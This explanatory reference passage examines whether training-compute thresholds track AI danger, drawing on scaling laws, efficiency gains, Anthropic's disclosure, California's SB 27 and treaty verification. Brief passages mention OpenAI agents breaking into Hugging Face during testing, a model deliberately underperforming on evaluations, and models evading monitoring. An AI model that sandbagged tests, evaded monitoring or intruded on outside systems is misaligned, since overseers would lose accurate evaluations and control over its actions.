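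Nobody can fill in this table with real figures because there is no reliable list of dangerous models. Researchers can instead examine the chain of correlations that Heim and Koessler described, from compute to errors on the training task, then to capabilities, and then to risk. The evidence is strongest for the first link.

### What scaling laws predict

Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers measure the errors with loss, the average of −ln *p* over many tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. They often convert loss to perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 6 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens.

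A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates loss to the size of the run. On logarithmic scales the relation is close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, according to *Scaling Laws*. Developers can therefore train a series of small models, extend the line, and decide whether a run that will occupy their computers for months is worth the money. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind laboratory fitted this version:

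*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grows. Hoffmann's team estimated *E* at 1.69, *A* at 406, *B* at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

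Because training compute is roughly 6*ND*, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less data. The next table uses a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, close to what the team recommended.

| Training compute | Predicted loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.92 | 6.8 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.85 | 6.4 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.80 | 6.1 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.77 | 5.9 |

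Each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller improvement than the one before. The figures extend the formula far beyond the models the team trained, and other researchers have since disputed its constants, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than the exact values. The formula predicts loss, a measure of how well a model guesses text. If loss falls from 1.85 to 1.80, a regulator can't tell from that whether the model has learned to find flaws in software.

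### From prediction to ability

Benchmark scores also tend to rise with compute, but less smoothly. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, fitted a trend to models' scores and used it to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. His predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a set of hard tasks, and by about 18 points for individual tasks. The larger error is more relevant to regulators because they worry about particular abilities, such as designing a pathogen.

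Researchers can also make such forecasts from a model's release date. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods. Some predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or release date, and others first predicted an overall measure of ability. Release date reflects larger budgets and also better training methods, which compute doesn't capture, but a law could hardly use it to distinguish one new model from another.

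The newest figures come from OpenAI, whose chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models, starting with GPT-3.5, on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The loss measures how well each model predicts text from OpenAI's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

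The slow period is harder to explain for anyone who equates loss with ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. He also notes that OpenAI used little test data and that changes in how models divide text into tokens can distort comparisons.

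In his answer to OpenAI on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer compared loss with an overall capability score that Anthropic calculates, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026). GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's later model o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

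Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and doesn't affect this measure of loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Pretraining was improving only slowly at the time, according to OpenAI's figures.

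These results weaken the case for pretraining loss as a predictor of ability more than they weaken the case for compute thresholds. California's threshold includes operations used for reinforcement learning, and the EU's applies to cumulative training compute, so a developer that uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning moves closer to both. A threshold would still be a poor guide to ability if reinforcement learning added much more ability per operation than pretraining did. Outsiders can't test that without compute totals for each stage, which the leading companies usually keep secret.

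### How better methods erode a threshold

Developers also find ways to reach the same ability with less compute, for instance by choosing better data or changing how the model processes text. If the compute needed falls by a factor *f* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

*t* = ln 10 / ln *f*.

With *f* = 3, this gives 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years. An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 10²⁵.

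*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, collects three estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold a year.

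These estimates are close together, but they are still very uncertain. Epoch AI's figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of 231 language models that gives a range of about two to 22 months for the halving time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that the compute needed falls several-fold each year, "possibly even ten times or more", and warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

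| Estimate of progress | Yearly factor | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP to become 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 22 months | 1.5 | 6.1 years |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8 | 2.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 | 2.1 years |
| Amodei | 4 | 1.7 years |
| Epoch AI's "ten times" | 10 | 1 year |
| Halving every 2 months | 64 | 7 months |

A legislature that reviews its threshold every two years would act in time under the slowest estimate but far too late under the fastest. If efficiency triples each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, when President Biden set that threshold, would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026. That is below both the European and the American thresholds.

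Some improvements make training cheaper without reducing the number of operations. For example, better software can keep chips busier, so that a run finishes sooner with the same FLOP total. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimated that improvements to the computing system had contributed up to a twentyfold gain. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objected that the share of chips' top speed that large training runs achieve has varied less than twofold in six years. Whatever their size, these gains lower a developer's bill but do little to erode a threshold measured in FLOP. A threshold based on training cost would therefore erode faster than one based on compute.

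Epoch AI now suspects that most of the progress comes from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, efficiency may improve unevenly. Better collections of mathematical problems would reduce the compute needed to make a model good at mathematics, but might do little for its knowledge of virology. A single yearly factor for efficiency gains could be too high for one danger and too low for another.

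DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave a striking example of efficient training in January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests. R1's base model used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about a third of the EU threshold. By the standard of its time this was a highly capable model, and a rule that relied on compute alone would have missed it.

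### More compute after training

A user can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running it many times and keeping the best answer. If a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

This inference compute can be tiny compared with training compute. Take the earlier example of a model with 400 billion parameters, all of them in use. At two operations per parameter for each token, an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes

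2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁴ = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

A million attempts would take 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 0.02% of the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP needed to train the model. Repeated attempts help most when a computer can check the results, such as whether an attack on a test network got in. They help much less when someone has to test each answer in a laboratory, so the same threshold may be a worse guide to cyberattacks than to biological weapons.

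*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that heavy inference could let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP reach an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. The paper also reviews the EU threshold, Biden's order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them imposes a duty based on inference compute.

Resources for inference are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

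Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that AI laws assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs just as pretraining might be "hitting a wall". OpenAI's 2026 loss figures cast doubt on whether pretraining had reached such a limit. The rest of the warning has held up, since companies did turn to reasoning during inference, and large gains followed.

### Copies and specialist models

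Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and ability. DeepSeek released several smaller models alongside R1, trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1's help. One had 32 billion parameters and beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and coding. Training its base model on about 18 trillion tokens took roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the extra training added very little compute.

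A stronger model has to be built before anyone can distil it, so a threshold that misses the distilled copies might still cover the original and give regulators some warning. Regulators can't rely on this, because the original R1 was itself below the EU threshold.

Models for biology can be much smaller still. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was trained with less than 10²² FLOP. ESM3, a 2024 model that generates new proteins, took about 10²⁴. Neither is known to be dangerous, but AlphaFold 2 shows that a model can be at the front of its field with less than a thousandth of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption. Biden's separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained on biological data would have covered ESM3 but missed AlphaFold 2. Using loss doesn't solve this problem, because errors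 in predicting proteins and errors in predicting English are not on a common scale.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that outsiders had overestimated how much compute the company uses to train its models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI. Some had taken considerably less. He credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress, though he still regards compute as an important foundation for research.

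McCandlish's statement is direct evidence that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP misses some of the most capable models. By his account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall outside California's disclosure duty for new models, even if a larger model brings the company under the law. His statement also suggests that the common estimate of roughly 10²⁷ FLOP for leading models is too high for at least one major developer.

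McCandlish didn't give a total for each model or explain how Anthropic counts. The counting method could make a large difference, for instance if the company leaves out abandoned runs or the training of a larger model that a smaller one learned from. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a follow-up on X as confirming that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which rules out one obvious reason it might be too low.

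"Most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did. He had previously guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 series. After the disclosure, he suggested about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter, which comes to about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show that McCandlish's statement is plausible for a large modern model.

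This also fits an earlier statement from Anthropic. In March 2025, according to a note posted by Willison (2025), the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It expected its future models to be much bigger, but most of those it released in 2026 evidently still fell short of 10²⁶.

Anthropic has an interest in the claim, because it has proposed a legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish said that this lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, since the company believes it trains more efficiently. According to IT之家, he also said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The basis for this is unclear, because the agents were OpenAI's and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data.

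backslashN thought the disclosure was very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because frontier models might soon need too little compute to stand out. Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. He guessed that Fable 5.0 had taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since then save about a factor of three. Matching it would then still take about 10²⁶.

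### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Heim and Koessler's position has held up fairly well through 2026 because they proposed compute only as an initial filter. But a filter has to miss few dangerous models, since nobody looks closely at the ones it misses. McCandlish's disclosure therefore supports their method but counts against the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. A lower threshold with light duties is closer to what Heim and Koessler had in mind than a high one with heavy duties.

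The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are short-sighted. Ansari summarises her view as being that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, so more compute doesn't always bring more risk. Rapid gains in efficiency have confirmed that the relationship isn't stable. It also isn't monotonic across models built in different ways, but a developer that uses the same methods and more compute can still expect a better model. Hooker's evidence is therefore a good reason not to treat a threshold as a boundary between safe and dangerous models, but a weaker reason to ignore compute altogether.

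Many researchers now favour combining compute thresholds with other approaches. Ansari calls thresholds necessary but not sufficient, and would keep them to screen models in training while adding controls on how people run the models. The California Report by Bommasani and colleagues calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", and recommends that governments be able to replace the metric as well as the threshold value.

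In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that duties apply to developers with very large research budgets, whatever the size of a particular model. McCandlish's disclosure supports their proposal, because such a rule would cover Anthropic's smaller models as well as its largest. But the rule would miss a small firm that distilled a powerful model, and it wouldn't show which of a large company's models a regulator should examine first.

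Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute because it captures gains from better algorithms and data. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, the FLOP total falls but the loss stays the same.

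Perplexity is easier to manipulate than compute, though. It depends on the probability that a model gives to each token in the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the absurd example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would have infinite perplexity because it would give zero probability to words that appear in the test. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Compute leaves more physical traces. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that large training runs consume a lot of power, and that governments can restrict access to advanced chips.

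*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is the Anthropic reply that contained the capability scores. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网科技 reports that he also wants developers to track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

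Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress in capability loss fails to capture. Among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the leading models' scores did (uncertainty range 35% to 75%), even when the underlying model's loss stayed the same. Ivanov warns that this may not hold for the largest companies' closed models. If it does, about half of the progress does not show up in loss.

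### Where researchers agree

Nobody has surveyed the field on these questions, so the table gives a rough estimate of agreement as of early December 2026, based on published positions.

| Claim | Extent of agreement |
|---|---|
| With a given method, more training compute lowers prediction error in a predictable way | Very wide, and developers stake expensive training runs on it |
| The compute needed for a given ability falls over time | Very wide, but estimates of the rate differ greatly |
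| Training compute alone doesn't determine what a model can do in use | Wide, including among people who support thresholds |
| Compute is useful as a first filter | Considerable, with disagreement about how much should depend on it |
| 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP marks the point where models become dangerous | None, and the laws' own supporters don't generally defend the numbers this way |

The first three claims are about how models work, and most of the evidence for them comes from many separate training runs. The fourth claim also depends on what happens to the models that a filter flags.

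Researchers could estimate a compute threshold's false positive and false negative rates if developers reported each model's training compute and its results on tests of dangerous abilities. The reports would need to include models below the threshold so that researchers could count the dangerous ones it misses. A law that requires reports only from developers above 10²⁶ FLOP wouldn't collect that data.

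## What agreement each kind of compute rule would need

Reliable figures for how many dangerous models a threshold misses would settle only part of the case for a compute rule. A government also has to show that the danger is real, that it can enforce the rule, that the rule would help, and that the benefits would justify the burden. A mild rule needs much less agreement on these points than a severe one.

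### Five claims behind every compute rule

| Claim | What kind of question it is |
|---|---|
| The danger is real | Mostly scientific, though values decide which harms count and how small a chance matters |
| Compute tracks the danger | Scientific |
| Regulators can measure and check compute | Scientific and technical |
| The rule reduces the danger | Scientific, including predictions of how companies and other countries will respond |
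| The cost is acceptable | Economists can estimate the cost, but accepting it is a value judgement |

Experts can agree that the danger is real without thinking a catastrophe is likely. If they all put the chance of one at 1%, a legislature could reasonably act on that.

The claims about compute matter because a rule prevents no harm from models it doesn't cover or developers who evade it. Suppose a rule would halve the harm from covered models whose developers comply, but it covers only 60% of dangerous models and 80% of their developers comply. It would prevent 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%, of the harm, and the break-even formula should use that figure.

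Surveys that ask about each claim separately can exaggerate support for a rule. If a third of experts doubt only that the danger is real, another third doubt only that compute tracks it, and the rest doubt only that the rule would help, each claim has a two-thirds majority but no expert accepts all three.

### How the requirements rise with severity

The ratings in the next table are this reference's own analysis, not from a survey or a court. "Low" means credible evidence supports the claim and some serious experts accept it, even if many don't. "Medium" means most experts on the question accept it, and "high" means wide agreement, including among many opponents of the rule. For the cost, the agreement that matters is among voters and their representatives.

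| | Reporting | Mandatory testing | Power to block release | Cap or halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | Low | Medium, for a harm that testers can look for | High, for the model in question | High, for models above the limit in general |
| Compute tracks the danger | Low | Low | Low, if tests decide the outcome | High |
| Regulators can measure and check compute | Low, since honest estimates are enough | Medium | Medium | High, even against developers who cheat |
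| The rule reduces the danger | Low, since useful information is enough | Medium | Medium | High |
| The cost is acceptable | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Who bears the burden of proof | The developer supplies facts but need not prove safety | The developer shows that it passed or completed the tests | The developer under a licence, the government under a blocking order | The government when it sets the limit, then any developer that wants an exemption |
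| How easily a government can undo it | Easily, except for secrets that have leaked | Easily | It can lift a block quickly, but can't recall a model's published parameters | It can repeal a law, or leave a treaty more slowly, but can't restore lost research time |

The table shows how much agreement a legislature would need to justify each rule to the people it burdens and to give the rule a fair chance of surviving the next election. A legislature can pass any of these rules with less agreement. If a harm seems imminent and irreversible, a government could reasonably act on less, provided the rule expires soon.

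### Reporting and testing

Disagreement among experts can itself justify a reporting duty, because the reports help resolve it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes such duties as central to the California, New York and Illinois laws. Legislators can also revise these laws quickly. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that California lawmakers want to review one of the state's main AI laws less than a year after it took effect.

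Testing requires agreement on what to test for. Evaluators can check whether a model helps a novice with a biological weapon, but a test for loss of control is harder to design. The original FRONTIER Act would have required independent audits and scaled its duties to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A California bill introduced on 7 December, AB 1, would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers. It would also lower SB 53's threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026).

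Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues object in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that tests for dangerous capabilities can't find failures that nobody has thought of. A pass therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe, but mandatory tests are still worth having if they find some of the dangers.

### Who has to prove what before a release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would set safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. The third bill, a revised FRONTIER Act, has no binding federal safety standards.

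A licence requirement and a government power to block sales give the same result when the evidence is clear. When the evidence is ambiguous, a model that needs a licence stays off the market, while one that the government must act to block goes on sale. Since most evidence about new models is ambiguous, the choice between these two designs may matter more than where legislators set the compute threshold.

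*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposed in 2024 that governments introduce licences in stages. Developers would at first have to notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually get approval before starting. They might have to present a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, as operators of nuclear plants do. The paper assumed that compute would continue to drive progress, and acknowledged that its plan would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. Algorithms have since improved significantly, which weakens the argument for using compute to decide who needs a licence but not the argument for requiring safety cases.

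A rule about release also does not cover what a developer does with a model internally. OpenAI was still training and testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a ban on their release would not have prevented the incident. The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before internal use. AB 1 would let California's Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release in an emergency, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

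The case for blocking a release is strongest when a developer plans to publish the model's parameters. If the developer instead keeps them private and sells access, it can withdraw the model after a problem appears, although some harm may already have occurred.

### California's SB 27

A reporting or testing rule uses compute only to identify which developers must provide information about their models. A cap prohibits developers from using more compute than the limit, and no later test can correct a limit that was badly chosen.

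State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day as AB 1. The most detailed analysis comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. By their account, it contains two limits that would start on 1 April 2027:

- **A cap on research compute.** A very large developer could use no more than a set percentage of its computing power for frontier AI research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.
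- **A waiting period.** For a set time after a developer last changed a frontier model's parameters, it could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety work, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research.

The limits are meant to slow recursive self-improvement. They would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

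The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the waiting period blank, so nobody can yet judge whether the burden is acceptable. Who fills them in may also matter in court, since a legislature usually needs less evidence for a number than an agency does. Lifland and colleagues describe the two limits as part of the bill itself and say the Office of Emergency Services would gain power to impose others from July 2027, but Newsweek describes the two as limits the office could set.

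A cap on the percentage of compute used for research may restrain research less than it seems to. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research. A 30% cap would halve that at first. If the company's total compute then grew 2.6-fold in a year, the cap would allow 78 units for research, more than the company used for it before the law. The company could also raise its allowance by buying chips to serve customers. Mowshowitz, who endorses the bill, reports that the AI commentator known as Roon supports other parts of it but worries about this kind of cap.

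SB 27 depends on a different version of the claim that compute tracks danger, namely that less research compute means slower progress, not that a larger model is more dangerous. Less compute would slow progress if researchers have more ideas than they have the compute to test, but not if better ideas can replace experiments.

Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the waiting period's exemption for models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or less, which they consider a serious gap. A company could use a new, efficient model below that line to automate its research, and they think such a model could already outperform the older, larger models that the rule would leave available. The law would then push companies towards smaller models without slowing their research much.

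Enforcement would also start slowly. Each developer could choose how to count its operations, and independent checks of its monthly reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. The reports would cover how the developer divides its compute, what its models can do, and how much employees think AI speeds up their work. Each violation could bring a daily fine of up to $1 million or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves that percentage blank too.

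Even these supporters call a delay of a year or so in AI development "quite optimistic". They would use the time for safety research and wider agreements. Their estimate is a judgement, and no government has tried a similar cap that could confirm it.

The start date is ambitious because California laws normally take effect the following January, unless two thirds of each house vote to treat them as urgent. Congress could also override the bill. According to Newsweek, a draft of the Great American AI Act would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

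California legislators have also proposed stricter measures. Mowshowitz describes another bill, SB 11, as an outright moratorium, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the legislative package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

### What a thousandfold spread in treaty limits means

Several groups have drafted international agreements that would forbid training runs above a fixed size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four that specify the limit. Aaron Scher and colleagues set it at 10²⁴ FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set it at 10²⁷.

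The strictest limit would have forbidden the base model of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The loosest would permit most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. If training efficiency triples every year, a thousandfold difference in compute equals about six years of efficiency gains.

The limits differ partly because they do different things. The two drafts with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would require a licence from 10²⁵, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would monitor training from 10²². Koopmanschap and Barten class the figure of 10²⁵ as a strict limit, but Al Ramiah and colleagues introduce it as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. All four drafts would therefore control a run well above 10²⁵ FLOP in some way, but they differ on when to forbid it.

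That is still a large disagreement among people who already favour strict limits. They may differ about how capable a dangerous model must be, how much compute it would take, or how wide a safety margin to leave, and a number alone doesn't show which of these they disagree on. For a treaty limit to rest on scientific agreement, experts would have to at least roughly settle the first two questions, and governments would then choose the margin.

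### How far inspectors could check a limit

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: checking what known chips do, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They consider the first two feasible in principle. Inspectors could watch declared data centres with cameras, measure their power use and rerun parts of a training run to see whether the results match. As a last resort, they could shut the site down. New chips are easy to track because very few companies make them. TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.

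The main weakness is that chips can be hidden. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, draws about 10 megawatts, and its large cooling equipment is usually visible from space. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. When Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images, it found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below.

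The next table shows how long hidden sites would take to reach the proposed limits. It assumes that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed and that a training run achieves 40% of that.

| Size of hidden site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 chips | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

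A violator could break the strictest limit in a month with a site that satellites would probably miss. To break the loosest limit within a year, it would need to hide nearly 100,000 chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider difficult but not impossible. The strictest limit, which has the widest safety margin, is therefore the hardest to verify. As methods improve and dangerous models need less compute, a treaty would have to lower its limit, which would make it harder to enforce.

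Public records give a rough idea of how much could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the sites of only 15%. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips and doesn't cover whether governments would let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

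### If-then commitments

People who disagree about a risk can sometimes agree in advance on what they would do if specific evidence appeared. Holden Karnofsky set out this idea for AI, called an if-then commitment, in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The parties name a measurement, a triggering result, and a response.

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a voluntary policy that tied stronger safeguards to signs that a model could help people make weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025 it applied those safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model had this ability. The safeguards took effect without proof of danger because the company treated an unclear result as a reason to act.

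Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators adjust the compute limit when a model matches a set level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. Regulators would use a broad set of ability tests, so nobody would have to identify each danger in advance.

An agreement to respond only if a trigger is reached can appeal to people who disagree about how likely that is. Suppose the response would cost $1 billion. For a sceptic who sees a 5% chance of reaching the trigger, the expected cost is $50 million. For someone who sees an 80% chance, it is $800 million, which that person considers worth paying. This works when people disagree about what AI will be able to do, but it doesn't help much when they agree that an ability is coming and one of them thinks it is harmless.

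A hypothetical rule could apply to AI capable of automating AI research. METR measures the length of software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with 80% reliability.

- **If** any model, released or not, reaches 40 hours on this measure,
- **then** its developer may not use it for AI research for 90 days, while independent evaluators examine it. The restriction ends after 90 days unless the regulator shows a specific danger.

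Forty hours is the length of a working week and isn't known to be the point where danger begins. The parties would have to negotiate the figure, but they could do so before anyone knew which company would reach it first.

Critics of such rules argue that measurements arrive too late. If the best result, just over three hours in spring 2026, doubles every 3.6 months, the pace METR found at 50% reliability, it will reach 40 hours in mid-2027. A response that takes *d* months to start should therefore have an earlier trigger:

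trigger = 40 / 2^(*d* / 3.6)

The trigger should be about 22 hours if the delay is three months, but 1.25 hours if it is 18 months, a level models had already passed by the spring. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, according to Hashim and colleagues, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. An if-then rule can keep up with progress this fast only if the evaluators, legal powers and tests are in place before the trigger is reached.

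The other common objection is that developers would manipulate the measurement. A company could submit a weakened version of its model or give it too little time to reason. The model might also recognise the test and do badly on purpose. The rule could let evaluators choose the version and the computing budget, keep the tasks secret, and treat a refusal to cooperate as a trigger.

A second measurement would also help, such as the survey SB 27 would require on how much AI speeds up employees' work. If each measurement missed a dangerous model 30% of the time, and the misses were independent, both would miss it 9% of the time. But a company that cheats on one test may cheat on the other, so the real figure would be higher. If each gave a false alarm 10% of the time, at least one would do so 19% of the time. The 90-day limit reduces the harm from those false alarms.

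These safeguards address the objection about developers better than the one about models. No evaluator can yet guarantee that a test result reflects a model's full ability, so a result below the trigger would be weaker evidence than a result above it.

### Is it too early for a cap, or already late?

Some opponents hold that no present evidence justifies a cap, a view they can hold while accepting the danger. Their best arguments are that compute may be a poor measure of the danger and that a cap may not reduce it. A cap might miss dangerous models that need little compute, drive development abroad and delay new medicines. Chips and ideas could also accumulate during a halt, causing a jump in progress when it ended.

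Others think it is a mistake to wait for consensus. Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to start now on building the means to stop large training runs, because the work will take years and the need could arise sooner. At the launch of SB 27, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said that companies know the danger but won't risk falling behind their rivals (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). If he is right, developers could all want to slow down and still fail to do so without a binding rule. That is a strong argument for some kind of rule, and it doesn't require experts to agree on the probability of a catastrophe.

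Mowshowitz says he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks automated AI research could be less than a year away and that the risk of waiting is greater. One coauthor of *Analyzing SB 27* gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher by May 2027, and the others give even odds by later that year. These forecasts come from people who expect unusually fast progress. Most surveyed experts expect AGI, a broader milestone, much later, but the median expert underestimated how soon AI would handle long software tasks.

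Urgency makes waiting for agreement about the danger riskier, but it doesn't show that a particular cap would work. SB 27's supporters have a better case for some kind of early action than for the current 10²⁵ exemption, which could defeat the bill's purpose even if they are right about the danger. Opponents are right that nobody has evidence of how a cap would perform, but a government can't get direct evidence without trying one. A short-term cap could provide some evidence if inspectors checked the companies' figures from the first day, which SB 27 as introduced would not require.
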